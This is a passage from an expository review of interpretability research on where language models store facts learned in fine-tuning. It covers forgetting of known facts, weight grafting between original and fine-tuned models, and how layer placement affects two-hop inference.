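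The simulation used 128 new facts and *α* = 0.5. The part shared by all 128 corrections acts on every fact, old or new, with a weight of 0.5. The part specific to one new fact acts on that fact with a weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. The shared part is 64 times as strong, so the old answers can shift long before the model has learned the new facts one by one.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the role of overlap by varying the new names. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which country each invented place was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million new facts with realistic names, its accuracy on known facts was 39 percentage points below its peak. With random identifiers, the drop stayed between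 0 and 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

At 10,000 facts, the researchers also tested names between these extremes. The closer the model's vectors for the new names were to those for real cities before fine-tuning, the more the model forgot, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 10.3 for realistic names. This is what one would expect if old and new facts are stored in a shared memory that uses the name as its key. A general shortage of storage space would not produce this pattern, because every condition had the same number of new facts.

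### Whether the memory is in the MLPs

The toy MLP shows that a feed-forward memory can collapse in this way, but not that the MLPs caused the collapse in the transformer. Palit and colleagues, including Zucchet, found a similar collapse in an eight-layer transformer with no MLPs, and again when they added MLPs. In the model without MLPs, most of the shift came from the matrices that determine what an attention head copies and writes, and little came from those that determine which tokens it attends to. Stable attention patterns therefore don't rule out changes to the facts encoded in attention weights.

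Attention patterns may not always remain stable either. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) compares a model trained on new biographical facts with one trained only on facts it already knew, measuring attention to people's names in layers 12 to 24 of 28. The paper proposes adding some known facts near the end of training to restore the attention patterns, which implies that the new facts had disturbed them.

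Kaplan and colleagues tested location more directly by training different parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B while freezing the rest. The training data contained 8,000 questions that the model could answer reliably and 8,000 that it could not. They measured forgetting on other questions that the model had answered reliably before training.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
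| All attention weights | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| MLP input matrices (keys) | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| MLP output matrices (values) | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| All MLP weights | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Training only the MLPs gave almost the same results as training everything, including the damage to known facts. Although freezing weights limits where new facts can go, the close match with unrestricted training makes the MLPs the most likely place for them in this model. Training the output matrices alone gave weak results, which shows that ordinary training differs from a ROME edit, where only one such matrix changes. The evidence is less clear for the larger models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Kaplan and colleagues report that training all the attention weights in these models still let them learn enough new facts to cause forgetting.

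### Hidden facts and erased facts

Zucchet and colleagues describe the old facts as corrupted, and in places erased, but an old fact can also become inaccessible while the weights still encode it. Palit and colleagues pretrained their transformer on two groups of 2,000 people, each with its own set of possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers came from the second group's set. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined. Recall recovered without any replay of the old data, so the weights must still have encoded the facts during the collapse.

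To find the cause, the researchers took the average change in the model's output scores across the first group's facts and subtracted it from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. So most of the early damage came from a shift toward the new people's answers that was shared across the old facts and left the differences between them largely intact. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact.

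Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned it on invented people with random employers, birth cities, citizenship and languages, and tracked 422 facts that the model already knew. Recall of these pretrained facts again collapsed, recovered and then declined. When the new facts were instead about the manufacturers of real products, recall of the pretrained facts did not recover. In their explanation, a product gives hints about its maker, so the common push keeps helping with the new answers and training never reverses it. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

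In both cases, they could restore most of the lost recall by subtracting the largest rank-one component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. Subtracting a random rank-one matrix of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning had therefore left most of the pretrained facts in the weights, even where the model could no longer produce them.

This account may not fully explain the original collapse, because Zucchet and colleagues drew the old and new people's attributes from the same lists. When Palit and colleagues did something similar, giving the new people answers from both groups' sets, they saw only a slow, steady decline. Models can also lose access to facts in ways other than shifting toward new answers. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) attributes such losses in biography experiments to changes in how the model performs the task,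 and reports that freezing the lowest layers reduces them substantially, though less than replay does.

### How circuits change as a pretrained model learns new people

The eight-layer model had been trained only on biographies. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied four models that had already been through ordinary pretraining: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, with between 124 million and 1.3 billion weights. The researchers continued pretraining these models on ten million tokens of biographies of 50,000 people. Four fifths of the people were invented, and the rest had the names of real celebrities but made-up attributes. Each person appeared in the data between one and 27 times.

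At intervals during training, the researchers identified the circuit that recalled the new facts. They treated the attention heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, too many to patch one at a time at every stage, so they estimated the importance of each edge with gradients. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

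*S* = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · *g*ᵥ.

Here *z*ᵤ is the output of *u* for a normal prompt, such as one asking where a person works, and *z*′ᵤ is its output when the prompt names someone else. The gradient *g*ᵥ measures how strongly a change at *v* affects the model's loss, averaged over five steps between the two prompts. An edge scores highly if the information it carries depends on the person and the answer depends on that information. The researchers kept enough of the highest-scoring edges for the circuit on its own to reach over 70% of the full model's performance. In GPT-2 Small they kept 8,000 edges, about a quarter of the total, so the circuit is a large part of the network.

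The models learned new facts about celebrities faster than facts about invented people, even though the celebrities' made-up attributes could contradict what the models had learned in pretraining. This agrees with the finding that familiar names make later learning easier. Ou and colleagues did not examine whether the two kinds of fact ended up in different layers. Circuits identified from people who appeared only once worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits identified from the frequently mentioned people themselves. Apparently, the model retrieves well-learned and poorly learned facts by much the same route but represents some people better than others.

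The circuits changed in two phases during training. In the first, which Ou and colleagues call the formation phase, importance quickly became concentrated in fewer edges. They measured this with entropy, which is high when many edges matter equally and low when a few matter much more than the rest. Entropy fell rapidly until epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small (an epoch is one pass through the data), epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models. In the optimization phase that followed, the set of edges changed more slowly while recall continued to improve.

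To check that the choice of edges mattered, the researchers tested the sets of edges from four stages of GPT-2 Small's training, each with the model's weights from every stage. During the formation phase, all four sets performed about equally. By the end of training, the two sets from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than the two from before it.

Ou and colleagues describe a deep-to-shallow order, in which the middle and deeper layers first learn to extract facts and the lower layers then enrich their representations of the people. During formation, heads that attend to the person's name and copy information from it appeared in the middle and deeper layers of GPT-2 Small and Medium, where the circuit had contained almost none. Heads that respond to the relation became less common. After the turning point, the right answer also became readable at the last position from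 the middle-to-late layers onward.

The evidence for the first half of this sequence is stronger than for the second. Ou and colleagues infer the later enrichment from improved recall in a circuit whose structure stayed stable, but they did not intervene on the lower layers to test it. Recall could also have improved partly because the existing heads got better at extracting the facts.

The order resembles the one in the eight-layer model, where attention also developed before individual facts. Yet GPT-2 could already recall facts about real people, so one might expect it to reuse its existing heads for new facts. Name-reading heads may have seemed absent at the start partly because Ou and colleagues searched for circuits using the new facts, which the model had not yet learned. They did not trace pretrained facts in the same models, so the heads that later appeared in the circuit may already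 have been used to recall pretrained facts.

In a final experiment, Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of invented biographies after it had learned the first. More than 60% of the circuit's edges changed, far more than the stable attention patterns in the eight-layer model would suggest. The two measures can differ because an edge can lose importance when the information it carries changes, even if the head still attends to the same words. Ou and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.00003 for fine-tuning the eight-layer model. When they periodically replayed some of the first biographies, the model forgot less and parts of the earlier circuit became active again.

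## Invented film casts: two routes to a fine-tuned fact

The biography experiments suggest that fine-tuned facts are most likely stored in the MLPs, but MLPs run at every token, so this leaves open where in the prompt the model retrieves the fact. It could add the new fact to the residual stream at the person's name, as in the standard account of pretrained facts, or look it up only at the last token. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with hybrid networks that use the original weights at some tokens and the fine-tuned weights at others. They found evidence for both routes, and in some cases one route alone produced the answer.

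### Swapping weights instead of vectors

Researchers could use activation patching to look for a fine-tuned fact by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, copying a vector from one run into the other, and checking whether the new fact disappears. But a vector from the residual stream contains everything the earlier layers have added, so replacing it removes all of that along with the contribution under study.

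Suppose a model has learned in fine-tuning that Keanu Reeves starred in a film with Meryl Streep, and the prompt is "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". At the last position, attention in layer 8 brings 2 points of evidence for "Meryl" from the enriched name, and the MLP in layer 14 adds 3 more. If we replace the vector after layer 14 with the one from the original model, we lose all 5 points, but we would also lose them if attention had supplied all 5. If we instead restore only the layer-14 MLP's original weights, we lose the MLP's 3 points and keep the 2 from attention.

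Patching at an earlier layer can instead overwrite the information that attention uses to choose what to fetch from the name, and all later layers still run on fine-tuned weights. Patching only one MLP's output preserves the rest of the sum, so the objection applies less. But the inserted output comes from a run in which the MLP received a different input, whereas an MLP with swapped weights responds to the vector that reaches it in the current run.

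Weight grafting was not new. Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) had combined an original and a fine-tuned model by choosing, for each weight, which of the two versions to keep. That produces one merged network, which is the same at every token. Nief and colleagues let the choice vary along the prompt, which is why they call the method dynamic. The rule for weight matrix *c* at token position *t* is

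*W*(*c*, *t*) = *A*(*c*) if *γ*(*c*, *t*) = 0, and *B*(*c*) if *γ*(*c*, *t*) = 1.

*A* is the original weights, *B* is the fine-tuned weights, and *γ* is a mask of zeros and ones that the researchers set. They can switch a whole position to the fine-tuned model, or only the MLPs of certain layers at that position.

The hybrid network processes the prompt one token at a time, switching between the original and fine-tuned weights from token to token. At each position, every attention head stores a key, which helps determine how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which those positions copy. These stored vectors don't change when the network switches weights. When it processes "with" using the fine-tuned weights, it can therefore attend to a "Reeves" that was processed with the original weights.

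For the Reeves prompt, the most informative grafts are these:

| Graft | "Keanu Reeves" | "starred in a movie" | "with" | What a right answer would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entity only | fine-tuned | original | original | Enrichment is enough |
| Last position only | original | original | fine-tuned | Late recall is enough |
| Both | fine-tuned | original | fine-tuned | These positions are enough together |
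| Everything else | original | fine-tuned | original | Another route exists |

In the first row, the fine-tuned weights process the name and the original weights process the rest of the prompt. If the model still answers "Meryl", the new fact must have entered the residual stream at the name, and the original weights must have extracted it. In the second row, the vector at "Reeves" comes from a network that was not trained on the pairing, so the fact has to come from the fine-tuned weights at "with".

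A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a hybrid could fail simply because the two models' internal vectors drifted apart during fine-tuning and are no longer compatible. Nief and colleagues also suspect that mixing positions that encode the fact with positions that don't can push the model back toward common words such as "the".

### What the grafts recovered

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of four small models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B), so the new facts could be stored anywhere in the model. For each of three datasets, they generated 1,000 film descriptions, each with two actors, a title, a city, a genre and other details. They put each description into ten templates, which gave about 10,000 training examples per dataset. Five templates resembled articles, and five were shorter, mostly questions with answers or single sentences.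 The main dataset paired real actors in invented films. In the second, both the actors and the films were invented. The third kept real films and real actors but shuffled the casts.

In the tests, the model had to name one actor when given the other, usually without being told the film. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most probable next tokens. They chose this lenient measure because the model often gave a high probability to "the" or to a name already in the prompt, and because a name can begin with different tokens ("Rob" or "Robert"). Changing the cutoff altered the scores but not the overall pattern.

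The measure is lenient, as five randomly chosen examples from Gemma with only the last position grafted show. The right name ranked first, second, fourth and fifth in four of them and outside the top ten in the other, so four of the five count as successes. In the fifth-place case, the model gave the right name, "Uta", a probability of 0.8% and "John" one of 90%. Guessing popular first names can't explain the results, since the original models scored close to zero, but a success often means that the fact has left a trace, not that the model would state it.

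In all four models, grafting both the first actor's name and the last position restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Grafting all the other positions instead left accuracy near zero, about the same as in the original model. The words between the name and the end of the prompt are therefore not a separate route to the answer.

Gemma reached 53% with only the last position grafted, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. So for about half of the facts, the fine-tuned weights at that position could put the right name in the top five even though the original model had processed the actor's name. GPT-2 XL reached 28% with only the name grafted, so enrichment alone can also be enough for some facts.

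The two routes are not fully redundant, however. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, grafting every position except the last gave almost no right answers, although this graft includes the name. Enrichment alone therefore did little for these models on this prompt, but adding it to late recall took Gemma from 53% to nearly 100%. These results don't show which of two explanations is right. Fine-tuning may have changed the name's vector in a way that only the fine-tuned weights at the end can use. Or both routes may add some evidence for the answer, and for many facts only the sum is large enough to put the answer in the top five.

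The test prompt ended in "with", the word directly before the co-star's name, so it was unclear whether recall depends on the last position or on that word. Nief and colleagues also used a question that ended "A: An actor named", where the last token is not part of the wording that expresses the relation. The last position mattered just as before. When they added the film's title to the prompt, grafting the title alone did not recover the answer, but grafting both the title and the last position worked better than grafting the last position alone. The model can apparently use more than one of the names in a fact about two people and a film to recall it.

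### New casts, changed casts and real articles

At the level of positions, the same two routes appeared in all three datasets, which surprised Nief and colleagues. The model might have stored a new co-star for Keanu Reeves with its other facts about him, and handled an invented actor differently because it had no earlier facts about that actor. The shuffled casts could have been different again, because their new facts conflict with facts from pretraining.

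The shuffled casts come closest to putting a fact from pretraining and a fact from fine-tuning in the same model. When only the last position runs on fine-tuned weights, the original weights still process the actor's name and may add information about the actor's real co-stars there. The fine-tuned weights at the last position must then produce the new co-star anyway. But the researchers scored only the new answer and did not test whether the model could still recall the real casts, or how it did so.

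How well each route worked alone also depended on the training. In the main experiments, the models trained on the same templated sentences ten times and began to forget other things. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiments with a learning rate ten times lower and added ordinary web text and film reviews to the data. The pattern held, but enrichment alone and late recall alone became weaker. The apparent ability of one route to replace the other may therefore come partly from intensive training on repetitive text.

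In a more natural test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five rephrased versions of each. Again, the name and the last position together nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, and the remaining positions added nothing. Each route alone was weaker than with the templates, so the researchers also reported how often the answer was among the top 50 tokens. The test is better evidence that the two positions are enough together than that either is enough alone. Twenty articles are a small sample, and some of the films may have appeared in Gemma's training data before their release.

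### Which weights recall the answer

Fine-tuning on film casts teaches a model who starred with whom, but also the format of the sentences, including that an actor's name comes next. Grafting fine-tuned weights into the original model transfers both. To separate them, Nief and colleagues trained a task model on text in the same format that did not teach it the tested facts, and a relation model that did learn them. When grafting part of the relation model into the task model brings back the right answers, the improvement must come from the facts, because the task model had already learned the format.

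One version of this experiment used the reversal curse, the finding by Berglund and colleagues (2023) that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" do not learn "B is A". One model was trained only on sentences such as "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage", always in that order, and another was trained on both orders. Both models had learned the two names and the sentence type, but only the second had learned to produce Herzog's name when given Cage's. The researchers then moved weights from the second model into the first at the last position.

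An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value matrix determines what it copies from them. The output matrix converts what the heads have gathered into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers restored most of the performance, nearly as much as grafting all the attention weights along with the MLPs. Grafting the MLPs without the output matrices reduced top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

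Nief and colleagues conclude that the output matrix learns to write the name in a form that triggers the right lookup in the late MLPs. The query and key matrices matter little in this comparison because the model that receives the graft already attends to the right tokens. Grafting either of the two MLP matrices with the output matrix recovered some of the facts, but good performance required both the one that reads from the residual stream and the one that writes to it. The researchers had expected one of them to matter more. The result agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment.

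The name could still have carried some of the fact, because the one-direction model had learned an association between Herzog and Cage. A further experiment removed this possibility with a hybrid of three models: the original one, a task model trained on different people and films, and a relation model trained on the tested facts. At the last position, in the upper half of the layers, the hybrid took its output matrices and MLPs from the relation model and its other attention weights from the task model. At the actor's name, it used only weights from models not trained on the tested facts.

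Enrichment with the new fact was now impossible, but the hybrid still reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama when the attention weights at the name came from the task model. This is the clearest evidence for late recall, because the only weights that could supply the fact were in the upper half of the network at the end of the prompt. Using the task model's MLPs at the name instead left accuracy about where it was with the last position alone. The attention weights at the name produce the keys and values that later positions read, so a likely explanation is that training on the task makes a name easier to read from the end of the prompt.

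Nief and colleagues did not break down enrichment in the same way, so their experiments do not show whether it relies on the same weights as late recall. A graft at the name and a graft at the end can use the same matrices, because the network applies the same weights at every position. But late recall depends on the upper layers. If enrichment depends on lower ones, as it does for pretrained facts, fine-tuning must have stored the same film cast in two parts of the network.

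### Why the models differ

Late recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The component experiments therefore provide little evidence about the two older models, where the output matrices and late MLPs may be less important.

GPT-2 XL was the clearest exception, the only model that still answered many prompts correctly when the last position ran on the original weights and every other position ran on fine-tuned weights. The original weights could evidently extract a new co-star from what the earlier positions had computed. Nief and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that some of the words after the name help carry the fact from the name to the last position.

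Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, which can extract a fact even from a name that has not been enriched. The four models differ in too many other ways to confirm this, including training data, position encoding, MLP activation function and depth. Late recall was strongest in the two shallowest models, Gemma with 18 layers and Llama with 16, compared with 32 in Pythia and 48 in GPT-2 XL. Nief and colleagues mention GPT-2 XL's depth as a possible reason for its strong enrichment. The Gemma model had also already been instruction-tuned, so its "original" weights were not purely pretrained.

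### Whether early facts work differently

These results appear to conflict with the standard account. Geva and colleagues found that knocking out attention impaired the extraction of pretrained facts more than knocking out the MLPs did, while here the late MLPs are essential and most of the attention weights hardly matter. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods, since grafting, unlike knockout, does not delete computations.

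The two methods also differ in what they measure. Knockout tests whether the model needs a component, while grafting tests whether the component had to change for the model to learn the fact. The model needs a head that finds the actor's name, but if the task model already has that head, grafting in the relation model's version has no effect. The output matrix is also part of attention, and Geva and colleagues had found heads whose weights linked a name directly to the answer, so both studies place some of the factual association in attention.

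The results are also hard to compare because the studies used different models. Geva and colleagues worked with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while the component grafts covered Gemma and Llama as well as GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, the only model in both studies, fine-tuned facts relied comparatively heavily on enrichment, much as the standard account describes for pretrained facts. Ou and colleagues also judged that the circuits for newly learned biographies developed in line with that account, and their clearest results came from two other GPT-2 models.

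Recall of pretrained facts also varies between models, and Choe and colleagues found differences even within the LLaMA family. Comparing a fact Gemma learned in fine-tuning with one GPT-J learned in pretraining therefore can't show that any difference comes from when the facts were learned.

Geva and colleagues' results for the last position showed that late layers also take part in recalling pretrained facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares memorised answers with conflicting answers given in the prompt, by converting each layer's vector into token scores. In every model family tested, the two kinds of answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. We would expect this on either route, because attention could have carried the answer there from an enriched name, so the late separation is not evidence of late recall.

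Models can also reach pretrained facts in several ways. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* documents overlapping paths, though these all lie within enrichment, at the tokens of the entity's name. Grafting could settle whether a pretrained fact also has a second route at the end of the prompt, strong enough to produce the answer when the name's tokens don't carry it.

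### Grafting between pretraining checkpoints

Grafting is hard to apply to pretrained facts because it needs two versions of a model, one from before it learned the fact and one from after. Fine-tuning provides both. For a pretrained fact, the only version certain to lack it is the untrained network, whose random weights can't process a name or a sentence. But developers of some open models have released copies saved during pretraining, and a copy from just before the model learned a fact could serve as the earlier version.

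Weights can still work after such a transfer. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, but early in pretraining the models more often pick the repeated name, John. At step 2,000, the 160-million-weight model picked the right name in only 32% of cases. In the finished model, one attention head suppresses the repeated name more than any other does. The researchers put that head's final weights into copies of three Pythia models from about 140,000 training steps earlier. This recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement that the rest of pretraining would bring.

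Their patching results also illustrate the problem with replacing vectors. At the second "John" in the early 160-million-weight model, they replaced the vector with one from a matching sentence about someone else, which shifted the model's preference toward the right name by 0.95 on their scale. Random noise of the same size shifted it by 0.92, so nearly all of the effect came from destroying the old vector rather than from the information in the new one. However, the task involves choosing between two names in the prompt and requires no knowledge of the world.

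Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, did follow real facts through pretraining. They tested 40 saved copies of OLMo-7B and the finished model on 160 facts about topics such as capitals, company headquarters and film directors, and traced back from each answer to the heads and MLPs that had contributed to it. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and many changed roles along the way. Heads that contributed only to particular facts were the least stable. The overlap in this group between the last saved copy and the finished model was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but more than two thirds of all training steps lay between the two.

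The MLPs looked much steadier, but Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact. They treated each layer's MLP as a single unit and applied a stricter threshold to it than to an attention head, so they would have missed changes among its thousands of neurons. They also traced how information flows through each copy without exchanging weights between copies, and judged that even activation patching would take too much compute for so many versions of a model this size. Their results therefore can't show at which position a pretrained fact enters.

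Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) use "grafting" differently in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They train an update on a model that has only been pretrained, then add the entire update to the post-trained version. On Qwen3-14B, this made the model believe in invented companies and other entities about as strongly as training the post-trained version directly. The result is further evidence that weight changes can be transferred between checkpoints, but because the update applies to every position at once, it doesn't show whether the model relies on enrichment or late recall.

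Even with suitable copies, grafting a pretrained fact would be harder to interpret. Two copies thousands of steps apart differ in many facts and in general ability, and nobody can train a matching task model that learned everything in between except the fact of interest. Injecting invented facts into pretraining would avoid much of this problem. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used this approach to measure learning and forgetting in OLMo models after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, but did not examine where the models stored the facts. If researchers injected the same film casts at each of these stages and again in fine-tuning, they could apply the same grafts every time and compare facts learned early and late within one model.

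## Invented residents and mayors: one fact stored in many layers

The film-cast experiments tested whether a model could repeat a new fact, but not whether it could draw conclusions from it. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) tested both. It found that fine-tuning can store the same fact in both lower and upper layers, and that the conclusions the model can draw depend on which layers hold it.

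### Combining a new fact with an old one

A model has to chain two facts to answer a two-hop question. Feng and colleagues taught the model one fact from each chain during fine-tuning and relied on pretraining for the other.

| Dataset | Training sentence | Test prompt | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | John Doe lives in Tokyo | The people in the city John Doe is from speak | John Doe → Tokyo (new) → Japanese (pretrained) |
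| Mayors | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is | Senso-ji Temple → Tokyo (pretrained) → John Doe (new) |

The new fact is the first hop for residents and the second hop for mayors. Each dataset randomly paired 20 invented people with 20 real cities and stated each fact in one sentence. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on each dataset and showed it every sentence eight times. They trained all the weights except those that convert tokens to vectors and back.

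The model's score is the average rank of the right answer among all the answers in the dataset, counting from 0. With 20 options, guessing gives an average rank of 9.5. After fine-tuning, the average rank was 0.00 for the trained facts, 0.00 for the languages and 1.80 for the mayors of cities described by a landmark. No fine-tuning sentence mentioned a language or a landmark, so the model had combined facts from fine-tuning with facts from pretraining. The measure is lenient because an answer can rank above 19 others and still be improbable among all the words the model could produce.

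### Informative, upstream and downstream components

Feng and colleagues call the components involved an extractive structure and divide them into three groups. *Informative* components store the new fact in their changed weights. *Upstream* components turn the prompt into an input that activates the informative ones, and *downstream* components convert the result into the answer. In the language question, upstream components represent John Doe, informative ones add Tokyo, and downstream ones turn Tokyo into Japanese. In the landmark question, the upstream components include those that map Senso-ji Temple to Tokyo, and the informative ones link Tokyo to John Doe.

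A component here is an attention head or an MLP at one layer and one token position. Let *w* be its weights, *z* its input and *y* = *f*(*z*, *w*) its output. *L* denotes the weights of all later layers, and a prime marks the value after fine-tuning. *R* is the log-probability that the original model gives to the right answer, and *R*[*a* ← *b*] is the same quantity after *b* replaces *a*. The scores are:

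- Informative = *R*[*w* ← *w*′] − *R*
- Downstream = *R*[*y* ← *f*(*z*′, *w*)] − *R*
- Upstream = (*R*[*L* ← *L*′] − *R*[*L* ← *L*′, *y* ← *y*\*]) − (*R* − *R*[*y* ← *y*\*])

The informative score is the gain from giving a single component its fine-tuned weights, a very small weight graft. For the downstream score, the component keeps its old weights but receives the input that fine-tuned earlier layers would produce. The upstream score uses *y*\*, the component's average output over the dataset. Each parenthesized term is the loss from replacing the component's output with that average, one with fine-tuned later layers and the other with the original ones. The difference is large if the component matters more once the later layers contain the new fact.

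A chain of three components, each passing one number to the next, is enough to check the formulas. Component A outputs 1 when the prompt names John Doe. Component B links John Doe to Tokyo by multiplying its input by a weight, which is 0 before fine-tuning and 1 afterward. Component C links Tokyo to Japanese by multiplying its input by 2, and its output is *R*. In the original model, *R* = 1 × 0 × 2 = 0. Suppose every average output *y*\* is 0.

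| Component | Informative | Downstream | Upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, recognises John Doe | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B, John Doe → Tokyo | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, Tokyo → Japanese | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Giving B its new weight raises *R* from 0 to 2. C still has its old weight, but its input is now 1, so it outputs 2 instead of 0. Setting A's output to zero does not lower *R* while B has its old weight, but lowers it by 2 after B gets its new weight.

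Like Ou and colleagues, Feng and colleagues estimated their scores with gradients, multiplying each change by the slope of *R*. For the informative score, they used the slope in the original model, so the estimate can miss a component that helps only when others have changed too, as the output matrices and late MLPs did in the film-cast grafts.

### Where the new facts went

For residents, the informative scores were highest in the early and middle MLPs at John Doe's name. Both "John" and "Doe" had high scores, whereas causal tracing of pretrained facts had pointed mainly to the last token of a name. The downstream components were late MLPs and attention heads at the last position. For mayors, the informative components were mostly late MLPs at the last position, and the early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name were upstream.

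Some late attention heads at the last position also had informative scores in both datasets, so part of each new fact was stored in attention weights. Geva et al. and Choe et al. had already linked attention to the storage of pretrained facts, so this is not unique to fine-tuned ones.

The two datasets also allow a comparison that few other experiments offer, between pretrained and fine-tuned facts at the same place in the chain. The scores point to early and middle MLPs at the name for both a landmark's city (pretrained) and John Doe's city (fine-tuned). They point to late components at the last position for both Tokyo's language (pretrained) and its mayor (fine-tuned). In this model, where a fact is looked up appears to depend more on its place in the chain than on whether it was learned in pretraining or fine-tuning.

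The comparison is approximate because it identifies only regions of the network, and old and new facts could use different neurons within the same region. A high upstream score at "Senso-ji Temple" could also mean that the MLPs there recognise the temple, while other components supply its city.

### Freezing and resetting layers

Feng and colleagues then tested the locations without using gradients. They repeated the fine-tuning with either the first 24 layers or the last 8 frozen. In a second version, they fine-tuned every layer, then reset one of the two blocks to its original weights. The table gives the average rank of the right answer; lower is better.

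| Layers with original weights | Resident facts | Language questions | Mayor facts | Landmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
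| Every layer (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model still learned to recall every fact by this measure with either block frozen. But it mostly failed the language questions when only the last 8 layers could change, and the landmark questions when only the first 24 could.

The order of the layers may explain this. If a model stores John Doe's city only near the top of the network, it has few layers left to look up the language after it retrieves Tokyo. The landmark question does not contain the word "Tokyo", so the model must first work out the city from the temple. By then it has passed the lower layers and can't use a link from Tokyo to its mayor stored there, although that link works for "The mayor of Tokyo is". The vision-language models in *Too Late to Recall* missed answers for a similar reason, because they identified the pictured object too late.

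Freezing the first 24 layers even improved the landmark questions, from 1.80 to 0.50. With those layers frozen, training had to store the whole mayor fact in the upper layers, where it must be for the model to answer these questions. In ordinary fine-tuning, the lower layers can already produce the answer to the training sentence, which probably weakens the training signal to store the fact higher up.

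Unlike the frozen runs, which show where a model can store a fact, the reset runs show where ordinary fine-tuning puts it. Resetting the last 8 layers hardly affected direct recall, so the changes in the first 24 were enough to recall both kinds of fact. With only the changes in the upper layers, the model still ranked the right mayor at 0.95 on average, but it ranked a resident's city at 5.10, about midway between perfect recall and guessing.

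If redundant storage strictly means that any one copy is enough for recall, the mayor facts come close to having two copies. The upper layers contain only part of what is needed to recall the resident facts. Feng and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning stores facts across all layers but disproportionately in the early and middle ones. There are three times as many early and middle layers as upper layers, so the result does not mean that each lower layer stores more. An experiment with only two blocks of layers also cannot determine how many copies the first 24 layers contain.

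These results also bear on the dispute over where to edit a fact. An edit at almost any layer can produce the new answer, but the choice of layer may limit what the model can infer from the new fact. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend editing facts at every layer.

### How pretraining prepares the model for new facts

Fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" does not train the model to answer questions about the language spoken there. It can answer them only if the training algorithm happens to store the fact in a form that the model's existing components can use. Feng and colleagues propose that these components develop in pretraining, when the model is trained on the implications of facts it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned where someone lives and is then trained on a sentence saying which language that person's neighbours speak. It could memorise the sentence, or it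 could learn to retrieve the city and derive the language from it. The second solution also works for people it learns about later.

The hypothesis predicts that the order of the training data matters. To test this, the researchers assigned an animal to each of the 20 cities and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7b on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, showing the facts first, the implications first, or both mixed together. They then fine-tuned each model on the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could name the matching animals.

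The models trained on the facts first, or on facts and implications mixed together, did much better than the one trained on the implications first, although all three had learned the sentences about the original 80 people. A model trained on John Doe's tiger before his city cannot derive the animal from the city and has to memorise it. The implications-first model still improved slightly on the new people's animals, so there must be another, unidentified way to learn such inferences. It may also have done worse partly because its training ended with the facts, whereas the other two models saw implications until the end.

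A second experiment avoids this confound by transplanting a weight change. The researchers took the model that had learned the facts and then the implications, and subtracted its weights from before it learned the implications. They added the difference to another copy of OLMo-7b, which had learned different cities for the same people:

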